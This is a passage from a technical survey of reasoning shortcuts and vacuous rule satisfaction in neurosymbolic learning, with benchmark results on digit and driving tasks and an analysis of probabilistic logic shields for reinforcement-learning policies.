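- Every combination of concepts must lead to exactly one action. The weaker one-way rule fails here, because it permits both actions on an empty road.
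- When the extractor divides its probability between two readings that call for different actions, the inference layer must become less certain of the action. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

The result also concerns a network that has reached the optimum on unlimited data. It describes what the labels could determine in principle, and a network in a real training run may learn much less from them.

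For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, any weighted mixture of perfect solutions is also perfect, so two deterministic solutions already imply infinitely many solutions. An extractor that treats its concepts as independent cannot represent some of these mixtures. For example, when the input shows a pedestrian, it cannot express certainty that exactly one of "pedestrian" and "red light" is true while leaving open which one. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would also give "neither" a probability of 0.25, which training penalises when the label is "stop".

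In 2024, X.-W. Yang and colleagues asked whether a low error on the labels at least limits the error on the concepts. Their answer depends on knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. For the driving rule, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the labels are "go", the complexity is 2. The maximum is 3, which requires every label to leave only one combination. They proved that whenever the complexity is below the maximum and the extractor is unrestricted, some extractor has no label error but an unlimited concept error.

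Concept error can be unlimited because the theorem measures it by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concepts, which goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. An extractor that is completely certain and wrong about one kind of scene is enough to make the error infinite. So the theorem shows that label error doesn't bound concept error, but it doesn't show that a typical extractor is wrong about everything.

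Restricting the extractor makes a guarantee possible. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied tasks in which the input has *k* separate parts and the same extractor processes each one, as with pairs of digits. They require that if all the parts show the same concept, the label reveals which concept it is. Sums of digits satisfy this, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. They show that the concept error then shrinks at least as fast as the *k*-th root of the label error.

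The root comes from cases where the reader makes the same mistake on both digits. Suppose it mistakes a 4 for a 7 with probability *p*. It then reads a pair of 4s as a pair of 7s with probability p², and predicts 14 where the label is 8. If such pairs occur in the data, the label error is at least a constant times p², so *p* is at most a constant times the square root of the label error. With two digits, a label error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error on the order of 10%, and halving the permitted concept error takes about four times as many examples.

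If the condition fails, there may be no protection at all. For example, a network might have to label two pictures of bits by whether the bits differ. The pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label, as do 0, 1 and 1, 0, so the network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still get every label right. The theorem doesn't cover the driving example either, since pedestrians and traffic lights are different concepts in a shared image.

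### Checking a set of rules, and repairing it

He and Li (2025) reduced learnability to whether a certain constraint problem has a unique solution. Takemura and colleagues take a similar approach and ask how hard it is to determine whether the solution is unique. They assign a concept label to each network output and treat the rules as restrictions on which assignments are allowed.

In the simplest example, four outputs A, B, C and D stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. If each digit may be used only once, A can be any of the four digits, which determines D. The two remaining digits go to B and C in either order. This gives eight valid assignments, seven of which are shortcuts.

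Exchanging two labels at a time and checking whether the rules still hold can miss some shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that every such exchange must break a rule if a set of rules is to be free of one-to-one shortcuts, but that this is not enough. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each output is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two labels breaks this rule, but replacing each label with the next turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 0, which is also valid.

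They leave open which conditions would be sufficient. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines that question by studying when symmetries like this rotation account for the alternative solutions of real rules.

Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general. A single wrong assignment that satisfies the rules proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but no short way to prove that there are none is known in general. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting problem behind knowledge compilation. Finding the smallest repair, the fewest constraints from a given list that leave only the intended assignment, is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

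These are worst-case results, but the searches that Takemura and colleagues ran on eight benchmark tasks took about half a second or less. On the two driving tasks, which have 21 outputs each, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The team encoded these tasks with a handful of synthetic examples, so a full training set might exclude some of these shortcuts.

The repair procedure finds a shortcut, picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended assignment, and adds a constraint that fixes that output to its intended label. It repeats this until no shortcuts are left. In the four-digit example, fixing B to 1 forces C to be 2 and leaves two assignments, and fixing A to 0 then leaves one.

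The digit tasks needed only one or two added constraints. The driving task based on real dashboard images needed 21, one for each output, so the repair could not build on anything the rules had done. On a synthetic driving task, also with 21 outputs, Takemura and colleagues report that the procedure had not succeeded after 100 rounds. They connect this with the NP-hardness of minimal repair, but that result applies only to finding the smallest repair. The procedure they describe fixes a new output in every round, so it should finish within 21 rounds. The failure may therefore come from the implementation or the encoding.

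A constraint such as "B means 1" also differs from an ordinary rule because somebody has to supply a concept label by looking at an example and saying what it shows. Takemura and colleagues calculate how many such answers are needed if the questions are well chosen. With *r* possible labels and *k* shortcuts, the minimum is the base-*r* logarithm of *k* + 1, rounded up. For the four digits, the minimum is two, and two questions are enough. In unfavourable cases, somebody has to ask about every output on which the valid assignments disagree.

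Most of this analysis assumes that each label belongs to exactly one output. Consider a task with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If no two digits may share a label, the intended reading is the only one that works. Without that requirement, a network can read the 2 as a 3, the 3 as a 2 and the 4 as a 3, and all four sums still hold. Takemura and colleagues count two such shortcuts in this task and four in another digit task, and the one-to-one requirement removes them all. An ordinary network can merge two concepts, so finding no shortcuts under that requirement is reassuring only if something in the design prevents merging.

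### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A network can therefore satisfy it by never predicting P, which is called vacuous satisfaction. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from misread concepts.

One example is a digit classifier that gets no labelled examples of the digit 6, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The rule is meant to teach the network what a 6 looks like, but the network can also satisfy it by never classifying a rotated image as a 9.

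Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to "9" for the rotated image, and *q* the probability that it gives to "6" for the original. If we treat the two as independent, the rule holds with probability

1 − p(1 − q).

Raising *q* improves this at the rate *p*, and lowering *p* improves it at the rate 1 − *q*. Suppose training starts at *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05. The rates are then 0.9 and 0.95, so the pressure to recognise the 6 is almost as strong as the pressure to stop classifying the image as a 9. As *p* falls, the first pressure weakens. At *p* = 0.1 it is only 0.1, while the second is still 0.95 if *q* has not changed. When *p* reaches zero, the rule is perfectly satisfied and provides no further training signal for recognising 6s. The labelled 9s counteract the fall in *p* only as long as the network cannot distinguish a real 9 from an upside-down 6.

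A car could fail in the same way if its designers used the one-way rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" to train it on unlabelled video. An extractor that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule whatever the car does, and a hard constraint layer would let the car drive on. Combining the two-way rule with action labels helps somewhat, because every "stop" label then requires the extractor to report a hazard. But the extractor can still report the wrong hazard. In the earlier example without lone pedestrians, the map that never reports pedestrians is both a reasoning shortcut and a case of vacuous satisfaction.

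Vacuous satisfaction is usually easier to detect than a reasoning shortcut. A classifier that has never learned the digit 6 gets the 6s wrong, so a few labelled 6s in the test set are enough to reveal the problem. An operator can also count how often the network predicts P. A shortcut such as the swapped map passes both tests.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, propose changing the training objective. They attach an extra variable to each "and" and "or" in the formula to represent how the constraint is satisfied, and express the constraint as a loss over distributions that is compatible with the ordinary training loss. In their experiments, the method improved both generalisation and constraint satisfaction.

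Takemura and Inoue instead encode the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement, so the error from a violated rule goes directly to the predictions responsible. In tests on handwritten digits, this reduced vacuous satisfaction and misread concepts compared with earlier methods.

Some of the improvement on misread concepts may simply come from how the rules were written. In Takemura and Inoue's encoding of the task with four sums, the rule for a total of 5 penalises every reading except a 2 followed by a 3, although ordinary addition would also allow 3 + 2 or 1 + 4. The rule therefore excludes the wrong readings by itself and comes close to labelling the digits.

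## How common are reasoning shortcuts, and what prevents them?

To find out whether a trained network has a reasoning shortcut, researchers need test images with concept labels as well as action labels. They usually score the network's predictions of both with F1. For a concept such as "pedestrian", F1 combines the share of reported pedestrians that are real with the share of real pedestrians that the network reports. A perfect score is 1, or 100%. Most studies average the scores over all the concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

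### Digits

SATNet (2019), a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, seemed to have learned Sudoku from pictures of the puzzles. In 2020, Chang, Flokas and Lipson found that the training labels had revealed which digit each picture showed, and that without this information the network solved none of the test puzzles. A year later, Topan, Rolnick and Si got it working again by first grouping the digit pictures by appearance. A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice than SATNet's failure because the network still gets the answers right.

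*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reported the first systematic measurements of reasoning shortcuts. The team trained networks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks in which every combination of concepts occurred, until each method had produced 30 networks that fit the labels almost perfectly. On the parity of three bits, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On the sum of two handwritten digits, the share was 83% for the semantic loss, 97% for DeepProbLog and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. These networks processed both digits together, so they could swap the digits and still get the sum right, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are equal. When the team made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero for every method on both tasks.

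Processing the digits separately did not prevent shortcuts once the training data had gaps. In a second test, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Reading a 4 as a 3 and an 8 as a 9 leaves their sum at 12, and the networks could misread other digits in the same way and still get all 16 sums right. Networks trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits, so the networks must have been misreading them consistently.

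*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) later reported the same pattern in several existing methods, which got 98% to 99% of the digit sums right with concept scores between 0.21 and 0.27.

### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA, the dataset behind the stop-or-go example, has about 23,000 dashboard-camera images, each labelled with 21 concepts and with which actions are safe (forward, stop, left or right). In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reported 72% and 34%. For some actions, the 2023 network predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene that called for that action.

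Song and Hoehndorf used a simpler version in October 2026, with six concepts and only the actions "stop" and "forward". All the methods chose the right action in about 77% of the images, while their concept scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. When the team removed one term from their own training objective, the concept score fell from 0.36 to 0.11, but action accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.6%, so an engineer monitoring only the actions would not have noticed the change.

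Shortcuts do not account for all of the missing concept accuracy. Song and Hoehndorf also trained a network with a label for every concept, which leaves no ambiguity about what the names mean, and it still scored only 0.46. In the 2023 experiments, an extractor trained purely on concept labels reached 60.3%. Small or partly hidden objects are hard to recognise, and some annotations are poor. Concept labels can raise the score by about 0.1 on the newer task and about 20 points on the older one. These networks also made many mistakes on actions, so none meets the strict definition of a shortcut, which requires a perfect fit to the training labels.

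### Using the concepts under a new rule

The test suite rsbench, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduced in 2024, includes a synthetic copy of the driving task. Since a program draws the scenes, researchers can decide which concepts appear in training and which only in the test. The suite's authors trained five kinds of model on the normal traffic rule and then tested them on an ambulance task, in which the vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency. The table gives the F1 scores:

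| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then learns a simple formula that maps them to actions. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

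Every model got worse, but the results for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are the most informative, because an engineer can replace their written rule and keep the extractor. The ordinary network has no such rule, so its collapse is weak evidence about its concepts. No model in the comparison had correct concepts, so it isn't clear how much of DeepProbLog's loss of 0.18 comes from misread concepts and how much from the change of scenes.

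These scores do not measure how often shortcuts occur in practice, because the suite consists of tasks that provably allow them. For a new task, rsbench includes a tool that counts the possible shortcuts before any network is trained. With three bits and every combination in training, it finds 6 maps that fit the labels if the rule is "all three are 1", and 24 if the rule is parity. The 6 are the ways to reorder the bits. Parity also stays the same when any two bits are flipped, which multiplies the number by four. With a single training example, the parity count rises to 192.

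These counts also help explain why separate processing worked so well in 2023. If each bit has its own detector, the detectors can't reorder the bits, but two of them can still flip their bits without changing the parity. If all the bits share one detector, it has to flip all three or none, and flipping all three changes the parity.

### What the remedies cost

Processing each digit separately takes little extra work. With dashboard camera images, someone has to supply boxes around the objects or use another network to find them, and that network makes its own errors.

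The 2023 team also tried three additions to training on the 16-pair digit task. One was the reconstruction penalty described earlier. Another was an entropy term, which rewards the extractor for using all the digits about equally often. Finally, some images had concept labels. Each cell gives the score for sums, then for digits, in percent:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
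|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single addition solved the problem for any method. Reconstruction cannot stop a model from consistently swapping digits. The entropy term cannot either, because the wrong digits can be spread just as evenly. The entropy term worked well for two of the three methods when combined with concept labels. The semantic loss benefited less, probably because it predicts the sums with a separate network layer, and that layer can get them right without good concepts.

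On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. The entropy term alone, which needs no labels, raised the concept score to 48.1%. Reconstruction was impractical on this dataset because redrawing a street scene requires first separating pedestrians from the background.

In the worst case, an annotator would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the labelled combinations and still misclassify the others. Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed. The extractor is given a few typical examples and classifies new images by their similarity to them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image for each digit. This is enough to choose between digit assignments that fit the sums equally well, provided that images of the same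 concept look alike to the network, as handwritten 4s do. Pedestrians in traffic vary far more, and in their 2026 overview Marconato and colleagues list prototypes among the remedies that have failed to remove every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

Contrastive learning needs no labels. It trains the extractor to give the same concepts for two altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images, which discourages it from merging concepts. It is easier to train than reconstruction, but it has no proven effect on the number of shortcuts. The alterations also have to preserve the image's meaning, which rules out turning a 6 upside down, since that produces a 9.

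Another remedy is to train one extractor on several tasks, so that a misreading has to produce correct labels on all of them to go unpenalized. In the 2023 experiments, a model trained with the semantic loss on addition alone, using three pairs of digits, scored 99.5% on sums and 0.0% on digits. When trained on addition and multiplication together, it scored 100% on the labels and 99.8% on the digits. This approach requires a second set of labels, and the second task has to rule out the misreadings that the first allows.

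Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. If the network has to predict the sum and whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1. If it has to predict the sum and the product, it could exchange 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because neither result depends on the order, although Marconato and colleagues write that these two tasks leave only the intended reading. All three tasks together would rule out this exchange. A remaining shortcut is easy to miss even with four digits, which is a good reason to count shortcuts by computer.

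By August 2026, researchers had tried only four of the ten remedies in this overview on BDD-OIA, and none of the four had prevented every shortcut.

### Adding rules

Adding rules can also narrow down the possible readings. Takemura and Inoue began with the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 and added up to three more, such as 0 + 2 = 2. With four sums, their matrix method read 41.1% of the test digits correctly. This is about the share of 0s and 1s among the test images, so the network had apparently learned the two digits that the sums determine and misread the rest. With seven sums, it reached 99.5%. NeurASP, an older method, improved just as much.

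Much of NeurASP's early gain depended on how the programmers wrote the rules. With five sums, it scored 97.4% when the program listed the permitted digits for each sum and 41.1% with ordinary addition. Adding sums also added new training images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of logic.

DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% in all of these tests. Takemura and Inoue attribute this to its difficulty in escaping shortcuts, but a problem with the training or set-up seems more likely. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 has only one solution, so any network that fits it must read 0s correctly. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues also measured about 43% for DeepProbLog on a task with the same four sums.

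Takemura and Inoue also measured vacuous satisfaction on the task with unlabelled 6s. DeepProbLog classified 87.2% of all digits correctly but none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, but only 42.4% of those in a second handwriting dataset.

For driving, an engineer might add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. But if a rule is wrong and the layer treats it as certain, it can exclude scenes that really occur, and training then gets no useful gradient from them. Song and Hoehndorf therefore made their added rules soft. A combination of concepts that breaks a rule keeps its place, but the method multiplies its probability by

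e^(−βλ),

where λ is the weight of the rule and β sets the strength of all the rules together. On the six-concept driving task, this gave a concept score of 0.36, compared with 0.33 when the same rules were hard.

The effect was larger on digit sums, where adding a rule about the order of the two digits raised the concept score from 0.26 to 0.50. When the system also used the rules to choose the most probable digits for its predicted sum, the average score was 0.92. But Song and Hoehndorf had built the data so that this ordering rule held, and a sum alone doesn't reveal the order. Somebody had to know which ambiguity mattered and have a true rule that resolved it. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the system moved towards the shortcut.

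### Doubt instead of correct concepts

Ordinary systems are confident about concepts even when the labels cannot determine what those concepts mean. Researchers measure this with the calibration error, the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. In the 2024 experiments on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts was 84 percentage points. On digit sums, its error was 69 points for the digits but only 2 for the sums, so its confidence in the sums did not reveal that it was misreading the digits.

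BEARS, the method from that paper, trains several extractors that all fit the labels but disagree about the concepts. Each new member maximises

log p(correct labels) + γ₁ · KL(member, ensemble average) + γ₂ · H(member),

where KL measures how far its concept probabilities differ from the ensemble's, H measures its own uncertainty, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. Suppose one extractor reports every pedestrian and every red light as "red light", and another reports them all as "pedestrian". Their average gives each name a probability of 0.5. Both still recognise green lights, so the ensemble stays confident about those.

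BEARS reduced the concept calibration error from 69 to 37 points on the digits and from 84 to 58 on BDD-OIA. For the concepts relevant to stopping and going forward, the error fell from 75 to 14. The method requires training several extractors, usually five to ten. Song and Hoehndorf's later test supports the main result. An ensemble of three had a calibration error of 0.18, while the other methods had between 0.33 and 0.35. However, its concept score was only 0.29, so it identified the concepts in the scenes no better than the other methods did.

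Uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of concept labels a network needs. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels only for the concepts the network was least certain about. With uncertainty estimates from BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. With DeepProbLog's own estimates, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random.

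### The dispute over independence

Most systems treat the concepts as independent given the image, because this makes the sums over combinations much faster to compute. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption also prevents a network from expressing justified uncertainty. The paper's example is the earlier task of telling whether two pictured bits differ. For a picture of 0 and 1, the network should give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of one half each, because the label fits either reading.

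Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. To be certain that the bits differ, the network must give "1, 1" and "0, 0" no probability:

ab = 0 and (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.

The first equation requires one of the two to be 0, and the second then requires the other to be 1. The network therefore has to assign probability 1 to one reading, even though the data gives no reason to prefer it. The driving rule is slightly less restrictive. To assign "stop" a probability of 1, the network needs (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0, where *p* and *r* are the probabilities of a pedestrian and a red light. At least one of these must be 1, but the other can take any value.

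*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) argues that the tendency to settle on one solution comes from applying these methods improperly rather than from assuming independence. The equations above still hold, so an independent extractor cannot represent an even split between solutions and also predict the label with certainty. Settling on one solution does no harm when a system only needs a correct label, but it does when people inspect or reuse the system's concepts.

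Neurosymbolic diffusion models allow concepts to depend on each other while keeping some of the speed of assuming independence. The network starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. It treats concepts as independent within a step, but each step depends on what earlier steps revealed. In the two-bit example, it can first reveal 0 or 1 for the first bit with equal probability, then choose the opposite value for the second. The pairs "0, 1" and "1, 0" each come up half the time, and the label is always right. If it revealed both bits in the same step, it would choose them independently, and could not ensure they were opposite while keeping both pairs possible.

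Training combines an objective for recovering hidden concepts, another for the labels, and an entropy term that favours covering all the readings consistent with a label. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues report that the method matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training only one model. The drawback is that sampling requires approximations, because finding concepts that fit a given label is NP-hard in general.

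*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the symmetries of the rule to identify which readings the labels cannot distinguish, and derives a formula that gives those readings equal probability.

### When the network also learns the rules

Some systems, such as concept bottleneck models, learn the rules as well as the concepts. They can develop joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but together still give the right labels. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and training never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. A network might represent even digits as 0 and odd ones as 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two digits of the same kind and 1 for odd followed by even, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for even followed by odd.

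There can be far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones, because an error in the concepts can now cancel an error in the rules. Some are harmless because the network has only swapped the names of concepts and adjusted its rules to match. People can correct the names afterwards by comparing the concepts with a few labelled images, but this doesn't work if the network has merged two concepts into one.

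Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels help less when the rules are learned than when they are fixed. The labels can make the concepts accurate and still leave the rules wrong. In the rsbench driving test, the concept bottleneck model received about 700 concept labels and had the best concept score, 0.61, but the worst action score. The rsbench paper attributes this to the model's final layer, which was too simple for the traffic rules.

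### Pretrained vision-language models

A vision-language model has learned from huge numbers of captioned images, so it already associates the word "pedestrian" with pictures of people in the street. If engineers use it unchanged as the extractor, the action labels no longer have to determine what the word means. Marconato and colleagues expect training on captioned images to work partly like concept labels and partly like learning many tasks at once, and they think it could plausibly yield good concepts in some domains.

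The CLIP-based model in rsbench gives some support to this because it lost only 0.09 under the emergency rule, less than any other model. Its concept score was just 0.43, but rsbench had to read the concepts from the model's internal activations with a method that can add noise. rsbench did not test CLIP directly on whether a picture showed a pedestrian, so the result doesn't show how well CLIP would work as a concept extractor.

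These models make basic mistakes, which is evidence against relying on them. In the same overview, Marconato and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, in which vision-language models failed to identify some simple visual concepts. A system trained on the models' answers would learn these errors too. As of August 2026, the overview still described whether such models have reasoning shortcuts themselves as an open question.

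An unchanged pretrained extractor therefore probably removes much of the ambiguity about names and leaves ordinary recognition errors, which engineers can measure on labelled images. Two common ways of using these models would bring the ambiguity back. If engineers continue to train the extractor on action labels alone, training again won't penalize changes that make it report pedestrians as red lights. If they ask a language model to invent both the concepts and the program that uses them, the result can resemble a joint shortcut. Stein and colleagues found in 2025 that language models given this task sometimes produced symbols with little connection to the input, in programs that were still highly accurate.

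## What does a logical shield do to a policy trained for reward?

In the driving tasks so far, every training image came with the correct action. A policy trained for reward has no such labels, and if running red lights increases its reward, it will learn to run more of them unless something prevents it.

### Rejecting an action or making it less likely

The older kind of shield rejects unsafe actions outright, and Pranger and Könighofer describe two ways to do this. The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias what the policy learns.

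The probabilistic logic shield of Yang and colleagues adjusts the probability of every action instead. Let π(a|s) be the base policy's probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and let P(safe|s, a) be the probability that the action is safe, according to the rules and the sensors. The shielded policy is

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) π(a|s) / Σ_a′ P(safe|s, a′) π(a′|s).

In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a maze has a ghost on its left with probability 0.8 and a ghost on its right with probability 0.1. Moving towards a ghost causes a crash, and staying put is safe.

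| Action | Base policy | Probability safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.5, the probability that the base policy acts safely. For the shielded policy, this probability is 0.77.

A rejecting shield needs yes-or-no facts, so it would round the readings to "ghost on the left, none on the right" and block the move left. The agent would then be safe with probability 0.95, which is higher than with reweighting. But rounding does harm when the danger is moderate. If the probability of a ghost on the left were 0.4, the rejecting shield would treat the ghost as absent and leave the policy unchanged, while reweighting would lower the probability of moving left from 0.6 to 0.49.

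Yang and colleagues prove that, by the shield's own estimates, the shielded policy is always at least as safe as its base policy. The proof also implies that the improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the base policy, divided by their mean. A shield therefore has no effect when all the actions are equally dangerous.

The theorem compares the shielded policy with the current base policy, which changes during training. If moving left earns far more than the alternatives, training may raise the base policy's probability of moving left to 0.977. With the rest split about evenly among the other actions, the shielded policy then moves left 90% of the time. The base policy can offset any reduction in this way unless the shield gives an action a safety probability of exactly zero, so reweighting is a hard constraint only for those actions.

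### Training through the shield

The formula for the shielded policy is differentiable, so training can trace the effect of a reward back through the shield to the base policy. Each update follows the average, over many runs, of

Σ_t [ Ψ_t ∇log π⁺(a_t|s_t) + α ∇log P_π⁺(safe|s_t) ].

Here Ψ_t estimates how much reward the action at step *t* led to, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. The first part makes rewarding actions more likely. The second makes the shielded policy safer, with a weight α that the designers choose. It is the semantic loss applied to the statement "the action is safe". (The paper prints it with a minus sign, as the gradient of a loss.)

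Yang and colleagues added the second part because the first lets some unsafe actions past the shield when the facts are uncertain, so the reward gradient "may still end up encouraging unsafe but rewarding policies". In the maze, going from 24% to 90% left moves raises the safety loss from 0.26 to 1.29. Whether training makes that change depends on the extra reward and on α, so the second part penalizes risk but does not forbid it. The logic program computes the safety of every available action, so training can discourage a dangerous move that the agent has never tried, which is an advantage over learning from accidents.

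The paper also proves that this training converges to an optimal policy if the shield has perfect safety information, so that every action in every state is known to be safe or unsafe. Unsafe actions then get probability zero, and the shielded policy is trained by ordinary policy gradient. For neural networks, standard policy-gradient theory guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

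Training with a rejecting shield can fail to find a good policy even with perfect information. It usually updates the base policy as if that policy had chosen every action without the shield. Blocked actions never appear in the data, so the base policy gets no feedback on them.

"Perfect safety information" requires more than perfect sensors. The rule also has to predict correctly what each action leads to.

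### The first experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three games. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent drives a lap and must keep off the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the team repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The team trained the sensors in advance, to an accuracy above 99% on 100 validation images, and kept them fixed while the policy learned. In a second condition, the shields received the true facts. The table shows the violations that accumulated during training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between versions:

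| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | Logic shield, perfect sensors | Logic shield, trained sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random effects | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
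| Car Racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that the logic shield reduced violations by 50.2% with perfect sensors and 51.3% with trained ones. Averaging the table's rows gives a slightly larger reduction, from 0.78 to 0.34 with perfect sensors and 0.33 with trained ones. The shielded agents earned about as much reward as the unshielded ones, or slightly more.

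Violations came close to zero only in the first version of Stars. The fires in that version don't move and every action has a predictable result, so checking the neighbouring squares for fire covers everything that can go wrong. In the other games, actions can have random effects, ghosts change position and cars keep sliding. Perfect sensors did not help much in those games, so most of the remaining violations must come from what the shield's model leaves out or can't predict.

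The same version of Stars also shows the danger described in the paper. With perfect sensors, an agent trained on the reward gradient alone had no violations and a normalised return of 0.66. With the trained sensors, its violations rose to 0.29 and its return to 0.95. A sensor error rate below 1% was apparently enough for the agent to learn moves that were both dangerous and highly rewarded. Adding the safety term reduced violations to 0.01 and the return to 0.74. No other version shows such a jump, so this is one clear case and not a general pattern.

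Increasing the safety weight α did not always make the agent safer. At α = 5, violations in this game rose to 0.50 and the return fell to 0.17. The best values were generally between 0.1 and 1.

### A driving rule without inertia

In Car Racing, the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The paper reports 18% more, but this appears to be an absolute difference of 0.18 on the normalised scale, from an average of 0.575 to 0.755. The relative increase is about 31%.

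The rule forbids the car from accelerating or turning left when there is grass only on the left, and from accelerating or turning right when there is grass only on the right. It does not account for speed or friction. If the car approaches a bend too fast, the rule still allows it to accelerate as long as the sensors detect road on both sides. By the time they detect grass on one side, the car may be unable to stop, and it slides off the track while braking, which the rule permits. The program also has a sensor for grass ahead, but the printed rule does not use it.

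This explains why the shield could not prevent accidents, but not why it caused more of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that when the sensors are insufficient, an agent has to act slightly unsafely in order to learn, and a rejecting shield prevents this. Their explanation is supported by a variant that ignored its shield half the time. Even with the imperfect trained sensors, its violations were 0.47 and 0.45 on the two tracks, lower than without a shield. The mismatch between the policy that acts and the one being updated may also have contributed.

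The logic shield used the same incomplete rule and did much better, but the safety term seems to account for most of the improvement. With perfect sensors, agents trained with the safety term but without the shielded reward gradient had violations of 0.14 and 0.20, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 for agents trained with only the shielded reward gradient.

The harm from rejection also varied. With trained sensors on the curvier track, the rejecting shield scored 0.51, slightly better than no shield. Two tracks and five seeds can show that a correctly enforced rule may make an agent less safe, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

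### The cost of looking ahead

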